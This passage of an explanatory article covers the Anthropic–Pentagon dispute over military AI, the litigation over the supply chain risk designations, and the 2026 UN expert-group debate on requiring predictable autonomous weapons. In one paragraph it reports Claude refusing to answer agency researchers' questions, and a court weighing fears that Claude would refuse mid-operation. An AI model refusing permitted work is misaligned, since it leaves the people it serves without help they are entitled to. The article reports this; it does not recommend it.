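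Anthropic and the department may have disagreed more about who should decide than about particular weapons. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

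The Pentagon also denied wanting the weapons that Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Human Rights Watch was sceptical in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), because a Pentagon memorandum in January had apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz replied to such worries that American policy and law already require human responsibility for the use of force.

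Neither Amodei, in his statement, nor Michael, in the remarks SecurityWeek reports, gave an error rate at which a model would become reliable enough. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it keep the company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations, and on 27 August the California court struck one down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

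On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. In apparently the same incident, the California court said, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for government. Anyone measuring a weapon's reliability would want evidence from the version soldiers will use, but the appeals judges had to decide only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, not how often Claude would refuse in combat.

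On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November 2026. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts under the designation that survived.

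## Why have states not agreed to require predictable weapons?

States could let each army set its own acceptable error rate and still agree that autonomous weapons must be predictable. They nearly agreed to this in 2026 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but removed the word "predictable" in the last days of the talks. The GGE had three years to draft "elements of an instrument", provisions that states might later turn into a treaty or something weaker. It works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a sentence.

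### How the word came and went

The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 did not mention predictability, but it prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also recommended that states make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control those effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. A crew that launched the radar-hunting munition over a town full of civilian transmitters would have had trouble meeting these provisions.

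By the time the GGE's final session opened on 31 August 2026, the draft stated that autonomous weapons should identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and that their functioning and effects should be predictable, explainable and traceable. A system is explainable if people can find out why it did something, and traceable if they can reconstruct how it came to do it.

The best public account of the debate is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of unofficial speech-recognition transcripts whose wording may differ from delegates' written statements. The transcripts show that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had removed the word "adequate" from the paragraph because some states found it ambiguous. He had also extended the predictability requirement to cover a weapon's effects as well as its operation.

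The chair kept the disputed terms in the revised draft he circulated on 3 September and, according to the United Nations transcript, added an explanation of what they required. That afternoon, Chile noted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three properties, and Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch reports that all four terms had been removed by the time the GGE adopted its report by consensus during the night of 4 to 5 September.

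### The arguments for and against

On 2 September Pakistan gave the fullest argument for keeping the terms. Another paragraph of the draft required a person to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that nobody can do this unless the weapon behaves predictably, and that the judgement means little unless the weapon does so consistently. After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who is accountable.

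The first half of this argument is strong, because someone who launches the munition has to judge its effects before they happen. The second half is somewhat overstated. Without reconstructing what the software did, investigators can sometimes still show that a commander ignored a survey or a test report, but they would find it much harder to tell a malfunction from a bad decision.

Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. It feared that the sentence would require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. Türkiye is right on the technical point, because no finite number of trials can show that an error rate is zero. Norway replied that the sentence, read in good faith, would not require certainty, but it was willing to consider a qualifier.

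Türkiye asked the chair to restore "adequately" or something similar. France made the same request. It noted that the GGE's 2023 report had used such a qualifier and that full explainability may not be possible or necessary for weapons that use machine learning. In the afternoon, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also supported a qualifier, according to the United Nations transcript.

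A qualifier would have answered the objection about certainty, but someone would still have had to decide what was adequate. An army could call the original munition adequately predictable over the town, where only about 32% of its matches are military radars. Australia's version was better than the others because it tied the standard to a purpose, requiring a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects were lawful. Under that standard, an error rate measured in the desert would be inadequate for a launch over the town, however many trials supported it. No delegation that spoke on 2 September proposed an error rate or a confidence level.

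Russia said that it still did not understand what the terms meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, but did not want the text to mention them without definitions. The United Arab Emirates said that the group had not agreed on a technical or legal definition of several of the terms. Ireland disagreed, saying that people in many disciplines understand them.

Russia had a point about at least one term, "traceable", which some people might take to mean that investigators can follow an attack back to the person who ordered it. The United Kingdom explained that in discussions of AI the term usually means being able to reconstruct a system's development, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Still, the group could have cleared up most of this confusion by writing definitions.

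The United States argued that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It wanted the paragraph to refer to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and proposed that states test weapons for reliability. Its wording would have states ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "can be understood", but did not include the words "predictable", "explainable" or "traceable".

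The American legal point is fair, because IHL regulates attacks and has no separate rule that a commander must understand a weapon. But a delegate from Utrecht University, who also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot apply the rules on attacks. On this view, the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality depend on predictability, even though it is not a separate legal requirement.

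Testing only for reliability would also leave out much of what a commander needs to know, because a reliable weapon, such as a landmine, can still have unpredictable effects.

China wanted to keep only the word "reliable", arguing that an international text should respect states' jurisdiction and their different national and military circumstances. This is the least convincing of the objections, at least for the paragraph under discussion, because that paragraph was worded as a recommendation ("should") and let each state choose its own methods.

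| Position on 2 September | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Keep all four terms | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Norway and the ICRC, among others |
| Add a qualifier such as "adequately" | Türkiye, France, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| Work with "predictable" and "reliable", but not "explainable" and "traceable" as drafted | India and Israel |
| Refer only to reliability | China and the United States |
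| Do not mention the terms without defining them | Russia |

Most of the states that criticised the paragraph could therefore have accepted some version of "predictable". If decisions had been made by vote, a phrase such as "adequately predictable and reliable" might well have passed. Under the consensus rule, objections from Russia, China and the United States mattered more than the number of states on the other side. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute this deletion to either. Much of the final bargaining took place in informal meetings.

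### Restating the law or adding to it

The dispute over words reflected a disagreement about what the GGE was for. According to the Philippines, one camp held that existing IHL was enough to govern autonomous weapons, while the other thought the weapons' complexity called for further safeguards.

Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling", and both Ireland and the ICRC cited Amended Protocol II, the mines protocol, as a precedent. The ICRC explained that one article of the protocol restates general rules for all weapons, and that the next four add restrictions designed for mines and similar devices. The protocol is a good precedent for adding technical requirements, since nobody could derive its limits on failed self-destruction from the general duty to spare civilians. But it does not show that states must add such requirements for every new weapon.

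States had a reason to oppose the paragraph on predictability firmly, even though it was only a recommendation and the GGE was not writing a treaty. Provisions that begin as recommendations can influence later treaties and lawyers' views of what the law already requires. Türkiye was worried about this. According to the UN transcript, it said on 4 September, before the GGE adopted the report, that it understood the text to create no new obligations. It added that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging that its rules were settled customary law.

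States also argued over the ban on weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". Israel wanted to delete "anticipated", because the corresponding article of Additional Protocol I refers only to effects that cannot be limited. It argued that the unexpected often happens in battle, and that IHL requires only a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on information available beforehand. Austria replied that the paragraph fully reflected existing obligations.

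Suppose the munition has a dependable timer and search boundary, but nobody has tested its new neural network on civilian transmitters. Its effects are limited to one hour and one area, but the crew cannot anticipate what it will attack there. The GGE's wording would probably prohibit the launch, whereas Israel's probably would not, although other rules on attacks might. Israel's worry about surprises seems exaggerated, because the paragraph required people to anticipate effects only "as required by IHL in the circumstances", which does not mean foreseeing everything.

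Singapore raised a similar concern in an earlier session on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the legal standard is forward-looking and "not of perfect prediction", and that air defence may leave only seconds to act. The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's effects in each attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The two positions on this issue were fairly close, but the ICRC wanted compulsory limits on targets, time and area.

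### Realistic tests and important changes

The wording on tests also mattered, because tests provide the evidence for any claim of predictability. The chair wanted the text to recommend simulations so that states would not use a battlefield as a testing ground. His August proposal dropped the word "realistic", which some found unclear.

States disagreed about whether and how to require simulations. Russia suggested "simulations in the operational environment". Brazil warned against any wording that might imply testing in real operations. The ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected environment as far as feasible. Ireland thought purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only when necessary, because other evidence might sometimes establish how a weapon would perform.

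Utrecht University's delegate noticed that the chair had also removed the word "variable" before "environments", which could let a state test a weapon in only a few of the places where it would use it. A classifier can do well in familiar scenes and fail badly in others, so removing the word could matter more than the choice between live and simulated trials. The delegate suggested tests in "representative and anticipated operational environments".

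A separate paragraph said that states must, as appropriate and in line with their obligations under international law, review a weapon again after any change with a "substantial impact" on how it finds and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial. The United Kingdom preferred "material", a standard more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair adopted that word on 3 September. The new word does not solve New Zealand's problem, because retraining can worsen recognition of some objects while average accuracy hardly changes. New Zealand had also suggested reviewing any change that "may affect" these functions, which would have avoided the problem.

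### What the adopted report leaves

The week after the GGE adopted its report, the chair presented it to a committee preparing the convention's Review Conference. He explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the agreed measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The December text had called for states to ensure that these effects "are understood". The chair had weakened the wording on 3 September because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure.

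The new phrase is close to the United States' proposal and does not specify who must be able to understand the effects. A state could argue that it complies because its engineers understand the munition, even if the officers who launch it do not. According to Human Rights Watch, states affirmed elsewhere in the report that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. They also removed references to design, development and ethical considerations.

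The loss of the four terms may matter less than it first appears, because other paragraphs covered much of the same ground. Utrecht University's delegate had pointed this out on 2 September, when it was already doubtful that the terms would survive:

| Term | Where the draft already covered it |
|---|---|
| Predictability | The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate |
| Reliability | The provisions on testing, bias and stable performance |
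| Explainability | The provisions on understanding a weapon's capabilities, limits and effects |
| Traceability | Only indirectly, in the provision on investigating incidents |

The paragraph that had contained the ban was still in the text on the evening of 4 September, when Türkiye listed it among the paragraphs using the word "must". The chair's summary for the preparatory committee mentions prohibitions but does not give their wording. If the ban kept "anticipated", deleting "predictable" probably made little difference.

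Deleting "traceable" did more harm. The Utrecht delegate had suggested replacing it with a sentence recommending that states keep records, such as operational logs, so they could review how a weapon had functioned. Without such records, an army may be unable to tell whether several wrongful strikes had the same cause.

Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had demanded some of the changes at the last minute, but it still regarded the report as a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia also welcomed the report, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and thought each state should decide what form human control takes. Both states could support the report because it did not settle this disagreement.

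### What the ICRC wants

The ICRC has called since 2021 for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The word "sufficiently" makes this definition closer to the Turkish and French position than it might seem from the GGE debate. Because the definition covers how a weapon is "designed or used", the same munition can be lawful over a well-surveyed desert and prohibited over an unfamiliar town.

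In its working paper for the August session, the ICRC argued that a treaty should keep all the elements in the draft and add two more (summarised in ICRC, 2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes one only through its use, for example when fighters shoot from it.

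The ICRC told the GGE that the second restriction would make a weapon much less likely to strike something that has become civilian again. If fighters leave a house while a weapon is searching for it, the house regains its protection, but a tank normally remains a lawful target. The restriction would allow the radar-hunting munition, since air-defence radars are military by nature. It would not by itself stop the munition from mistaking an airport radar for an air-defence radar, so a predictability requirement would still be necessary.

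The ban on targeting people would apply no matter how accurate a weapon became. A state that thinks better testing could eventually make such weapons acceptable has a reason to reject that ban, even if it would accept a ban on unpredictable weapons.

### What states require of themselves

Some of the states that resisted these words in Geneva use similar ones at home. The United Kingdom noted in the debate that the terms appear in various national and multilateral statements on responsible use. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States and Türkiye belong to NATO, so neither can object to the ideas themselves. But endorsing a principle within an alliance is different from accepting language that might become part of a treaty.

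The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more detailed than anything the GGE agreed. Testing must give sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further human input. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised defensive systems.

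This is in effect a requirement that weapons be adequately predictable. But the directive does not set an error rate, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress or other states. Its requirement of appropriate human judgement has also been less secure since the Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires the relevant people to appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and the system to be demonstrably reliable. China has not published comparable rules for its own weapons, but in papers for the GGE in 2018 and 2022 it listed features that would make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. One was that the weapon could learn and expand its functions in ways that exceed human expectations. To apply that test, a state would probably have to judge whether a weapon is predictable.

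National rules can be stricter than an international text because the government that writes them also interprets them. But other states can seldom check whether an army follows its national rules, and people near its targets have few ways to enforce them.

### Two more years

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, said 163 states supported its call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly adopts such resolutions by vote, but they do not oblige states to negotiate.

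The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, had declared their support for negotiating on the basis of the GGE's work. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that they did not succeed and that campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstructing the talks.

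The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. States gave the GGE two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a political document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

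The mandate gives supporters of a predictability requirement another chance to restore it, perhaps with a qualifier and a definition. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that objected in September can object again.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after talks within it had failed to produce a ban. Such a treaty could require predictability in whatever terms its members chose, without Russian, Chinese or American consent. But it would not bind those three states, which are among the most likely to build the weapons, unless they joined.
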